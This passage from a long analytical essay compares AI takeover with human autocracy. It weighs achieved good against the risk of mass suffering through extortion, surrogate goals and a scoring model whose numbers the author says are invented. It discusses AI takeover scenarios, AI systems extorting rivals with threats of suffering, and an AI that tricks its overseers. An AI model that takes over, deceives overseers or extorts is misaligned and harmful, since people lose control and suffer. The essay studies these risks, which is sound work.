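This complicates the asymmetry claim. In the cases so far, it was good when reflection led a ruler to care more about suffering, but Alice's threat works only because Bob cares about it. Suppose she demands ten galaxies and threatens to fill one with suffering. Bob does better by giving in if his suffering weight is above 10 and by refusing if it is below 10. If reflection raised his weight from 5 to 50, Alice would gain a reason to threaten him.

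Convergence might also change what people threaten each other with. Before reflecting, one ruler might dread blasphemy most and another the loss of ancient forests. An extortionist could threaten the first ruler with a galaxy of blasphemous statues, which would hurt nobody. If every ruler concluded on reflection that agony is the worst thing there is, agony would become the obvious threat to use against all of them.

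A defender of the asymmetry claim can reply that the same convergence would change Alice's values too. If she also gives suffering a weight of 100, then by carrying out her threat she loses the galaxy it uses and, by her own values, the equivalent of a hundred more. She then gains on average only if Bob gives in more than 91% of the time. Bob also has more reason to doubt that she would carry out the threat, since he knows how much she would hate to do it.

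This reply is good if concern about suffering is nearly universal, but much weaker if it is merely common. A threat of the kind Alice makes needs one power that cares about suffering and one that doesn't. Among ten powers, there are nine such pairs if one power cares, 25 if five care, nine if nine care, and none if all ten care. Spreading concern from one power to five would create more opportunities for extortion, although it would also give more powers a reason to treat their own workers well.

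It also matters whose suffering rival powers care about. Nearly everyone dreads their own agony, so nearly everyone is vulnerable to threats of torture. But people have a reason not to inflict agony only if they think it is bad no matter who feels it. If reflection made people dread their own pain more without making them care about the pain of others, it would make them more vulnerable to such threats and no less willing to carry them out.

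Two powers that were both indifferent to suffering would have no reason to threaten each other with it. An AI that wanted only paperclips could threaten to melt down the staples of a rival that wanted only staples, but neither would gain anything by tormenting a mind. An indifferent power could, however, use threats of suffering against a compassionate one. An AI takeover that succeeded on only half the planet could therefore lead to more suffering than one that succeeded everywhere, because people who care about suffering could still control the other half.

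An AI with only a slight aversion to suffering would be a poor target for extortion, though the aversion might still be enough to make it use painless workers. If it would give up at most a millionth of its resources to prevent suffering, nobody could extort more than that by threatening to cause suffering.

### Would the powers agree to a ban?

Powers that all dread suffering have a common interest in outlawing threats of it, because each would then be safer from the others. They do not need to agree on what the best future is. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, so the powers might not have to trust each other.

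But they do not find it obvious that all the powers would accept such a system or that it would last. Alice would be giving up a source of income, so she might demand payment for signing, which is just another way of extorting Bob. The technology that makes contracts unbreakable would also make threats unbreakable, so a great deal depends on whether the powers use it first for contracts or for threats.

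Enforcing the ban could also be hard. Althaus and his co-authors think future technology may favour defenders, as nuclear weapons already do. North Korea's economy produces only about $30 billion a year, but it can do so much damage that nobody dares to intervene. A power equally hard to invade could torture minds inside its own borders, and the others could do little except refuse to trade with it.

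Extortion could reduce the share of possible good that is achieved even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

### Which rulers would be more dangerous rivals?

Much of the research on this question follows Jesse Clifton's 2020 agenda on conflict between AI systems, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *Research* page that the agenda still influences its work. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) lists traits that would make an AI more likely to start or escalate conflicts that lead to mass suffering. They include spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk, and tendencies to make large threats and to punish wrongdoers too harshly.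 Human rulers can have all these traits too.

Taylor defines spite as a preference for frustrating what other agents want, and vengefulness as spite towards those who seem to have done wrong. A spiteful Alice benefits from carrying out her threat, so the threat may be worth making even if Bob never gives in. Humans seem worse than AIs in this respect. *What is malevolence?* reports that most dark traits tend to occur together, so a ruler who is narcissistic and Machiavellian enough to seize power is also more likely than most people to be spiteful.

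AI systems might learn spite by copying spiteful characters in their training text, or from games in which one side can win only if the other loses. Taylor suggests studying both possibilities. She also asks whether teaching an AI to resist exploitation makes it punitive. This would be an unfortunate side effect, since developers have good reasons to want an AI that is hard to exploit.

Conflict usually makes an agent's future resources less certain, so Taylor expects agents that don't mind risk to be more willing to fight. Suppose a rival offers 40% of the galaxy in return for peace, while a war would destroy a tenth of the galaxy and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will fight, because war would give it 45% on average. A human autocrat who would be almost as happy with 40% as with 90% will take the offer. But a ruler who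 wanted ever more shrines to himself might fight for the same reason as the AI.

Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics are especially prone to overconfidence because they believe that God or history is on their side. In 2014, for example, ISIS set out to build a caliphate with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, against a coalition backed by an American military that spent hundreds of billions. An overconfident ruler will make threats he should not make and refuse demands he should accept. A fanatic may also refuse to bargain over things he considers sacred. An AI capable of taking over would presumably estimate its chances better.

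Fanatics have an unfortunate advantage in making credible threats. If a fanatic who considers you a heretic threatens to kill you unless you help him, you will probably believe him, because fanatics have killed many heretics. If he promises to reward you for helping, you have reason to doubt it, since he thinks you deserve punishment. Althaus and his co-authors conclude that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. One of their examples is Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact.

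Alice is worse off if Bob believes her threats but not her promise to spare the animals than if he believes both. He has a reason to give in only if he thinks she will then leave the animals alone. If he expects her to hurt them anyway, he might as well keep his galaxies. A fanatic's victims may therefore refuse his demands even though they fully believe his threats.

An AI might be able to make both its threats and its promises believable. DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound by instructions that others can inspect. This would help cooperation, because two AI systems could each promise to cooperate if the other had made the same promise. It would also make extortion more effective, so a smaller share of threats would be carried out, but perhaps many more would be made. A human autocrat with obedient AI could bind himself in the same way, so this ability distinguishes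 both of them from past rulers more than it distinguishes them from each other.

Davidson concedes in his note for Forethought that a human ruler could match an AI's skill at bargaining over threats by taking AI advice. A cautious autocrat would probably take that advice, but a fanatic might regard any suggestion of compromise as treason.

However, skill only helps an agent avoid what it wants to avoid. In 2022, Clifton and two colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk considered two reasons why capable AI systems might still end up in terrible conflicts. The systems might fail to avoid conflicts that were bad for them, or a conflict that was terrible for us might not be bad for them at all. An AI indifferent to our suffering could bargain very well and still choose a policy that led to some threats being carried out, because it would not count the suffering as a loss.

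A spiteful or fanatical human autocrat therefore looks more dangerous than an AI, but an indifferent AI looks more dangerous than an ordinary person. An average human with good advice has a reason to prevent threats from being carried out, because he would hate the resulting suffering. A paperclip-making AI lacks this reason, but the human's aversion to suffering would also make him easier to extort.

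### Training against spite

One safeguard is to test an AI for traits such as spite and train them away. Taylor proposed measuring these traits in current models and testing what makes them stronger or weaker. Nobody can safely stage a real conflict between superintelligent systems, so researchers have to hope that behaviour in small tests predicts behaviour in large conflicts. Taylor was fairly uncertain that the methods would carry over to more advanced AI.

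Taylor also pointed out that the method is most useful for an AI that is out of its operator's control, and that it offers little protection against a spiteful autocrat. An AI that fully shares its operator's aims will probably remove the trait by itself if the operator dislikes spite, and an operator who likes spite won't let anyone train it away.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since replaced this agenda with one on the personas of language models, which targets spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. Researchers have made progress on some of the training methods. Inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026) addressed by also training on safe examples with a variety of ordinary prompts. The Center reports that the unwanted trait then appeared no more often than in models trained on clean data. But this result concerns unwanted traits in general,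 and is only weak evidence about whether a model would be spiteful when bargaining over a galaxy.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Another safeguard changes what the target cares about rather than the threatener's character. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a *surrogate goal* in a 2017 blog post. Arbital's decoy *W* is a related idea.

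Suppose Bob runs a business and lets an AI negotiate for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could tell his AI to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on those advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. But if the AI refuses and she carries out this threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

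With a surrogate goal, Bob's AI would care as much about some harmless event as about Alice mistreating animals. Surrogate goals are meant to prevent suffering when the AI refuses to give in and Alice carries out her threat. They don't stop extortion, since Bob would still lose resources whenever his AI gave in.

For this to work, Alice has to believe that the AI cares about the substitute. She also needs a reason to prefer threatening it, since a threat against the animals would work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his AI slightly less willing to give in to threats against the animals, but if Alice failed to notice the substitute, he would have changed how his AI responded to real threats for no benefit. Surrogate goals also fail if Alice is spiteful and wants Bob to suffer a real loss, because burning money would not satisfy her. They would therefore be least useful against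 the people who most want to do harm.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments on whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had to decide whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each version. A model succeeded if it gave in to the substitute threat as often as it had originally given in to the real one.

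Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Training GPT-3.5 on suitable examples worked best, followed closely by a three-step method. In this method, a model checked for a substitute threat, rewrote it as the corresponding real threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Because the model giving the final answer had not been told about surrogate goals, it could not refuse on the grounds that the threat was harmless.

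The researchers also checked whether the models had started to care about burning money in general. In 1,216 situations without a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The three-step method also had little or no effect on the models' general abilities.

These models are old, and the test was easy in some ways. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real negotiator could call the police or make a counteroffer. Some of them at first refused every threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. Most importantly, nobody played Alice, so the experiments show that a model can treat a substitute threat like a real one,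 but not that a rival would choose the substitute. The experiments also used threats to money and reputations, not to minds.

### Conflict without the costs

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In another kind, the powers agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. DiGiovanni likes these methods because they don't require anyone to agree on what is fair. They also don't require anyone's values to converge through reflection. Alice can remain indifferent to animals, as long as she doesn't object to getting the same result with less waste.

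The simulated soldiers might suffer too, so the powers would have to find a way to settle the question without creating them.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. If conflict becomes less harmful, each side may demand more, and the other, expecting this, may refuse to take part. The two sides might also insist on different improvements and fail to agree on one. Early mistakes could rule out the approach. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so a ruler who waited until the first threat could be too late.

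### What a single ruler changes

A permanent ruler with no rivals would end most of these dangers at home. The ruler could take whatever they wanted without extorting anyone, and nobody else would have the power to threaten them. Both AI takeover and human autocracy have this advantage over a world of many powers.

The period before one power wins could be the most dangerous. Rivals who each hoped to rule alone would have strong reasons to commit themselves to terrible threats. If the winner had built machines to punish anyone who resisted, and had made them impossible to switch off to make the threat credible, the punishment could continue long after he had any use for it.

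A single ruler also removes only the rivals within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that even a very advanced society may be unable to tell whether aliens have settled a distant galaxy. They are discussing trade, but by the same reasoning aliens could make or receive threats. A compassionate autocrat who met an indifferent alien power would be in Bob's position. A paperclip-making AI would have no compassion for the aliens to exploit, but if the aliens were compassionate, it might be in Alice's position. Distance would make mistakes more likely. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, so a ruler would have to settle on a policy towards any inhabitants long before he could learn their response.

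## Scoring AI and human rule on both measures

The five cases differ in how much good they would achieve, how they could lead to the worst outcomes, and whether agreement that suffering is bad would prevent those outcomes.

| Case | Good achieved | Route to the worst outcome | Would agreement that suffering is bad block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autocrat with good advice | A small share | Neglected animals and digital minds | Only if his concern extends to them |
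| Cruel or fanatical autocrat | Usually less, since a fanatic would forbid most happy futures | Torture for pleasure or as punishment | Yes, if he comes to share it before he acts, which a contented sadist may never do |
| Indifferent AI | Almost none | Workers and simulated minds that suffer | Only if the AI cares as well as understands, and painless substitutes are cheap |
| AI with distorted human values | Anything from none to more than people would achieve | Minds that are miserable by mistake, or a goal with its sign flipped | Sometimes, but a flipped sign would turn aversion to suffering into a wish for it |
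| Rival powers | Less than they could achieve without extortion and war | Executed threats | Yes, if every power shares it; if only some do, the others can extort them |

A human autocrat will probably achieve more good than an AI, but he may be more likely to want people to suffer. To say which ruler is better overall, we have to decide how much good makes up for a given amount of suffering.

### A model with invented numbers

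Let the value of a future be the share of possible good it achieves, minus *w* times the share of resources its ruler devotes to suffering. An empty universe scores 0, the best possible future scores 1, and a universe devoted entirely to suffering scores −*w*.

Suppose a human ruler has a 5% chance of being cruel. If he is, he spends 10% of all resources on suffering and achieves nothing good. Otherwise he causes no suffering and achieves 10% of the possible good. His expected score is 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.10 × *w*, or 0.095 − 0.005*w*.

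Suppose an AI has only a 0.5% chance of spending the same 10% on suffering, and otherwise achieves 0.02 of the possible good. Its expected score is 0.0199 − 0.0005*w*.

I invented all of these inputs, though some are loosely connected to published guesses. The 5% lies within Herd's range of 1–10% for a truly horrible outcome. The 0.10 is at the top of MacAskill's range for humanity in general, so it is probably high for an autocrat. I made the AI's risk ten times lower to reflect Davidson's view that sadism and revenge are more likely in humans.

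The human is 0.0751 ahead on the good, and the AI is 0.0045*w* ahead on avoiding suffering, so the AI is better overall only when *w* is above about 17.

Now suppose reflection turns four in five cruel rulers into ordinary ones before they do any harm. The human's chance of being cruel falls to 1%, his score becomes 0.099 − 0.001*w*, and the crossover rises to about 158.

Finally, if the human keeps the original score and the AI's risk rises to 5%, the AI's score becomes 0.019 − 0.005*w*. Both rulers then cause the same expected suffering, so the human scores 0.076 higher whatever the value of *w*.

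| Ruler | *w* = 1 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 50 | *w* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 5% risk | 0.090 | 0.045 | −0.155 | −0.905 |
| Human after reflection, 1% risk | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.049 | −0.101 |
| AI, 0.5% risk | 0.019 | 0.015 | −0.005 | −0.080 |
| AI, 5% risk | 0.014 | −0.031 | −0.231 | −0.981 |

Reflection adds only 0.004 to the good that the human achieves, but it removes four fifths of the expected suffering. We would expect this from the asymmetry claim, and it is enough to reverse the ranking for anyone whose *w* is between 17 and 158. However, when *w* is above about 99, the reflective human's score is also negative. Someone with a *w* of 120 should prefer him to the AI, but should prefer an empty universe to either.

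The figure of 158 also assumes that reflection helps only the human. If reflection also removed four fifths of the AI's risk, the crossover would be about 88.

The case for AI rule weakens as the AI's risk of causing suffering rises, because an AI that achieves less good than a human can be the better ruler only if it causes less suffering. It could lose that advantage without being cruel. An AI that was certain to spend 0.5% of its resources on painful simulations would cause as much expected suffering, by this measure, as a human with a 5% chance of spending 10% on them.

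The AI could also outscore the human by achieving more good, as an AI with some training in kindness might. With the original risks, it would match the human at a *w* of 1 if it achieved about 9% of the possible good, and at a *w* of 10 if it achieved about 5%.

### Suffering that the model leaves out

In the model, ordinary autocrats are harmless, although the kind ruler who counted only people caused an enormous amount of suffering. If every ordinary autocrat spent 1% of his resources on digital workers who suffer, and nothing else changed, the crossover would fall from 17 to about 5.

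Reforming cruel rulers would then help much less. If reflection turned four in five of them into ordinary rulers who neglected their workers, the crossover would rise to only about 8, not 158. Most of the remaining suffering would come from rulers who already agreed that suffering was bad but did not extend that concern to digital minds.

This adjustment may be too harsh, because neglect probably produces less intense suffering than deliberate torture. We could give neglect a lower weight, but we would need to know what the workers felt.

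The 10% that a cruel ruler devotes to suffering may also be too high. A LessWrong commenter argued in reply to Davidson that a dictator's cruelty might not extend to distant galaxies. If both rulers devoted only 1% to suffering when things went badly, the crossover would be ten times higher, at about 167. A hell for 80 million people would take far less than 1%, but a fanatic who wanted to punish trillions of simulated sinners could easily use more.

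The model also leaves out rival powers. The risk of executed threats depends on both the ruler and its rivals, so we can't account for it by adding a fixed amount to each ruler's score.

### Where the suffering weight comes from

The weight *w* depends on both a moral judgment about how bad suffering is compared with equally intense happiness and a practical question of how much of each a ruler can produce from the same resources. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. If a star's energy could produce 20 times as much agony as bliss, someone who thought the two mattered equally would still have a *w* of 20, and would prefer the AI in the original model.

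Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give priority to preventing suffering. I think the best argument for a high *w* is that agony is urgent in a way that missing happiness is not. A person being tortured needs it to stop, but nobody is harmed if a happy person is never created. One person's happiness also doesn't relieve another person's pain. If a ruler told a prisoner that her torture had made possible a million blissful lives elsewhere, she could reasonably answer that she had needed the torture to stop and none of those people had needed to exist.

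Some people who find this convincing set *w* at 100 or 1,000. Others give extreme suffering absolute priority, which amounts to an infinite *w*. They would prefer the AI in the original model because it has the lower risk of extreme suffering, and they would prefer an empty universe to either AI or human rule.

Giving agony infinite weight causes a problem in borderline cases. If agony above some intensity has absolute priority and pain just below it does not, we would have to accept a trillion years of the slightly milder pain to prevent one second of the slightly worse pain. Since pain varies gradually, it is hard to see why any point on the scale should matter so much. A large finite weight avoids this problem, but it implies that enough happiness can justify any torture.

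The symmetric view is that *w* is 1, so a universe spent on suffering would be exactly as bad as the best universe would be good. The best defence of this view starts from the question of what makes a pain and a pleasure equally intense. If someone would willingly go through an hour of the pain for an hour of the pleasure, the two seem to balance in that person's own judgement. Giving the pain ten times the weight afterwards would count its badness twice.

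A defender of symmetry can also explain why suffering seems worse to us. An animal that is eaten loses all its future offspring at once, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Future minds need not have this limitation. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) quotes Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the happiness he felt during his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect he was exaggerating, but point out that minds very different from ours might be capable of much better experiences.

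This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about how suffering and happiness compare in the long run. It doesn't fully answer the prisoner example, though, because a person's willingness to suffer for her own later benefit doesn't show that others may make her suffer for their benefit. The symmetric view also assumes that bliss takes no more resources to produce than agony, which nobody can check yet. If both the symmetric weighting and this assumption are right, human rule scores much better than AI rule in every version of the model.

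### When value has an upper limit

The scoring so far assumes that twice as much good is worth twice as much, which many people doubt. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value grows in proportion to resources, the gamble is far better, because the near-best future would use billions of galaxies. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to think the value of a future has an upper limit.

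If value has a limit, it matters how we combine good and bad things. We could subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to the result, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call joint aggregation. Or we could apply a limit to each and then combine them, which they call separate aggregation.

They compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with another that has 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose the first unit of good scores 0.5 and each further unit closes half the remaining gap to an upper limit of 1, with bads scored the same way in the negative direction. Under joint aggregation, the larger future has 9 net units and scores 0.998, while the smaller one scores 0.969. Under separate aggregation, the larger future scores 0.999 for its goods and −0.5 for its one bad, for a total of 0.499. The smaller future still scores 0.969, so it now ranks higher.

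Separate aggregation can make a tiny amount of suffering very important. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a civilisation that has spread to all 10<sup>22</sup> stars it could ever reach. If one star system of good things gets it halfway to the upper limit, one star system of bad things gets it halfway to the lower limit. The civilisation would then lose half its value because of one bad system in 10<sup>22</sup>.

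In the original model, this view favours the AI, even though it treats good and bad symmetrically. An autocrat who achieves 0.10 of what the reachable stars could yield scores close to the upper limit, but so does an AI that achieves 0.02, so achieving five times as much good adds little. The AI's lower risk of cruelty matters more, because a ruler who spends a tenth of those stars on suffering scores close to the lower limit. The human's expected score is about 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, and the AI's is about 0.995 − 0.005, or 0.99.

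But that result assumes that every harmless AI achieves 0.02. If one in five instead achieves 0.10 and the others fill the universe with paperclips, the average is the same, but the AI's score falls to about 0.19 because most of these systems achieve nothing. The result also assumes that harmless rulers cause no suffering by neglect. The kind ruler's empire, with a thousand planets of starving animals, might score close to zero.

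MacAskill and Moorhouse think separate aggregation is the more natural way to combine good and bad, and they doubt that the value of bad things has a meaningful lower limit. If it did, a ruler whose universe was already close to that limit could improve it by adding any amount of torture in exchange for a small amount of good. Without a limit, the cruel ruler's tenth of the stars would outweigh any possible good by an enormous factor. Both rulers would then be much worse than an empty universe in expectation, and the AI would be about ten times less bad.

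Joint aggregation is more forgiving, but it also has a result that seems strange. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering are exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star could raise the value of this future from zero to more than half of the maximum, even though the million galaxies of suffering would remain.

Setting any limit at all also raises a problem. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including any aliens far beyond our reach, everything humanity does adds only a tiny amount to a vast total. Over that small range, value rises almost in proportion to resources, so the limit makes hardly any difference. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, it can matter, but the view sometimes implies rejecting an option that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

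### Being unsure about the weight

Someone who cannot choose between these views might average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three views, each of which assigns 1 to the best feasible future and 0 to extinction. Two of them assign −1 to the worst feasible future, and the third assigns −10,000. With equal credence in each view, the average value of the worst future is −3,334. If we use that figure as *w*, the AI scores far higher than the human in the original comparison, and it still scores higher after reflection has improved the human.

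However, the result depends mostly on the choice of scale. We could instead assume that the worst future is worse than extinction by the same amount on all three views, and set its value at −1. The best future would then be worth only 0.0001 on the third view. The averages would be about 0.67 for the best future and −1 for the worst, which gives a *w* of 1.5. Human rule would then score better than AI rule, even though the three views are the same as before.

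MacAskill and Moorhouse reject both of these scales because they make a view's influence depend on the size of the reachable universe. They find it more plausible to give each view a similar overall spread of values, or to compare the views in pairs. When all the options are better than extinction, both methods tend to give more influence to views that set no upper limit on value. But MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that such comparisons are "very thorny", and the choice between rulers may involve outcomes much worse than extinction.

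There may also be no exactly correct weight. Some philosophers think it is often neither true nor false that a given good makes up for a given bad. If every *w* between 10 and 30 were equally defensible, neither ruler would be better in the original model, because the crossover of 17 falls inside that range. After reflection, the human would be better at every *w* in the range. Reflection can therefore settle the comparison for someone with no precise view about *w*, provided it does reform cruel rulers.

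### Published estimates

Few people have published numerical estimates of how much value would remain under AI or human control. The clearest come from a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum between Matthew Barnett, a critic of some common arguments about AI risk, and Ryan Greenblatt.

Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value he would expect under human control. He thought aliens would achieve 50–90%. Barnett valued aligned AI built the next day at 100% and unaligned AI built the next day at 15%, which is within Greenblatt's range. He thought that if people waited a century, aligned AI would be worth only 50% and unaligned AI 25%. He added that he had not thought much about the exact numbers.

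The two men therefore disagreed less about how bad unaligned AI would be than about how bad delay would be. Barnett explained that he cared about the people alive now and their communities and values, much of which would be gone in a century. His percentages measure what he personally values rather than the share of possible good in an impartial sense.

Barnett also found it bizarre to expect AI to be worse than aliens, since AI systems, unlike aliens, learn from human data and people try to align them. Greenblatt replied, much as Davidson later would, that only AI systems that had taken over were relevant. He asked Barnett to imagine a system that had spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text, and that developers had then selected for getting results, which it often did by tricking its overseers. He said this scenario was somewhat worse than what he actually expected.

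Greenblatt's range fits the model's figure of 2% for the AI fairly well. If human control would achieve 5–10% of the possible good, as MacAskill expects, then 10–30% of that is 0.5–3%. But this calculation combines guesses from two people who may not mean the same thing by "value".

Greenblatt compared AI with the decisions he expected from Western institutions and AI companies, and Barnett compared unaligned AI with aligned AI, so neither was estimating the value of human autocracy. Their figures don't list negative outcomes separately, but Greenblatt had some in mind, because he mentioned sadism and lack of empathy when explaining why aliens might do worse than people. He said he had spent about one working day on the question.

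The difference between human control and autocracy matters especially in a related exchange. Barnett argued that, for a total utilitarian, it might make little difference whether AI was aligned, because most people are not utilitarians and economic efficiency would largely determine whether AI workers were conscious in either case. Greenblatt answered that this missed the key considerations, and that he expected nearly all the value to come from people who deliberately tried to create it, rather than from the side effects of economic production. Two rulers who both wanted good experiences, like the two hedonists, might each think the experiences the other created were worth only a hundredth as much as their own for the same computing power.

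Greenblatt expected thoughtful humans to converge substantially towards views like his, and AI to converge less. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he thought altruists could also do well through trade, for instance by buying computing power cheaply from people who mostly wanted fashionable land or beautiful stars. Another participant pointed out that some humans are known to be total utilitarians, but nobody knows what an unaligned AI would value.

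These arguments are much weaker for an autocracy, since altruists could offer the ruler nothing he couldn't take. *How to make the future better* includes a similar objection to dictatorship. One reader replied that competition in a decentralised world might derail philosophical progress, which could lose even more value. That reply might favour a patient autocrat, but only one who wanted philosophical progress.

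In a later discussion of AI-enabled coups, participants considered whether human takeover might be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. One took this to mean that a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. He concluded that making human takeover slightly more likely could be good if the risk of AI takeover was above 10%, because a human ruler would end the race to build dangerous AI. Others objected that someone planning a coup would have to trust AI systems with enormous power and might make an AI takeover more likely.

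The figure of a tenth was assumed for the sake of argument, and it does not allow for s-risks. If losing everything is the worst that can happen, no ruler can be worse than extinction. In the model, a cruel human's future scores −0.1*w*, so when *w* is 10 it scores −1, as far below zero as the best possible future is above it.

More recent work does not fill the gap. In a 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson leans towards AI takeover being less bad, but gives no percentages. Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research estimate deaths rather than value. Greenblatt does write that AI takeover would probably make the future much less good, and that odd goals left over from training could produce a universe somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than one optimised for suffering.

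*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates the value of the future, but it compares different arrival times for advanced AI, not different rulers. It finds that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI arrives after a medium delay than if it arrives soon, and 55–90% more than if it arrives late. Early arrival lowers the value mainly by increasing the risk that a few people seize extreme power, and late arrival lowers it mainly by giving authoritarian governments more influence. This supports the view that concentrated human power makes the future worse, but we can't calculate the value of an autocracy from these ratios.

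To compare the rulers, people with different values of *w* would need separate estimates of the good and the suffering, because even a good estimate of net value is calculated for one value of *w*. Suppose one future achieves 0.10 of the possible good and contains no suffering, while another achieves 0.20 and spends 10% of its resources on suffering. Both are worth 0.10 when *w* is 1. When *w* is 10, the first is still worth 0.10 but the second is worth −0.80.
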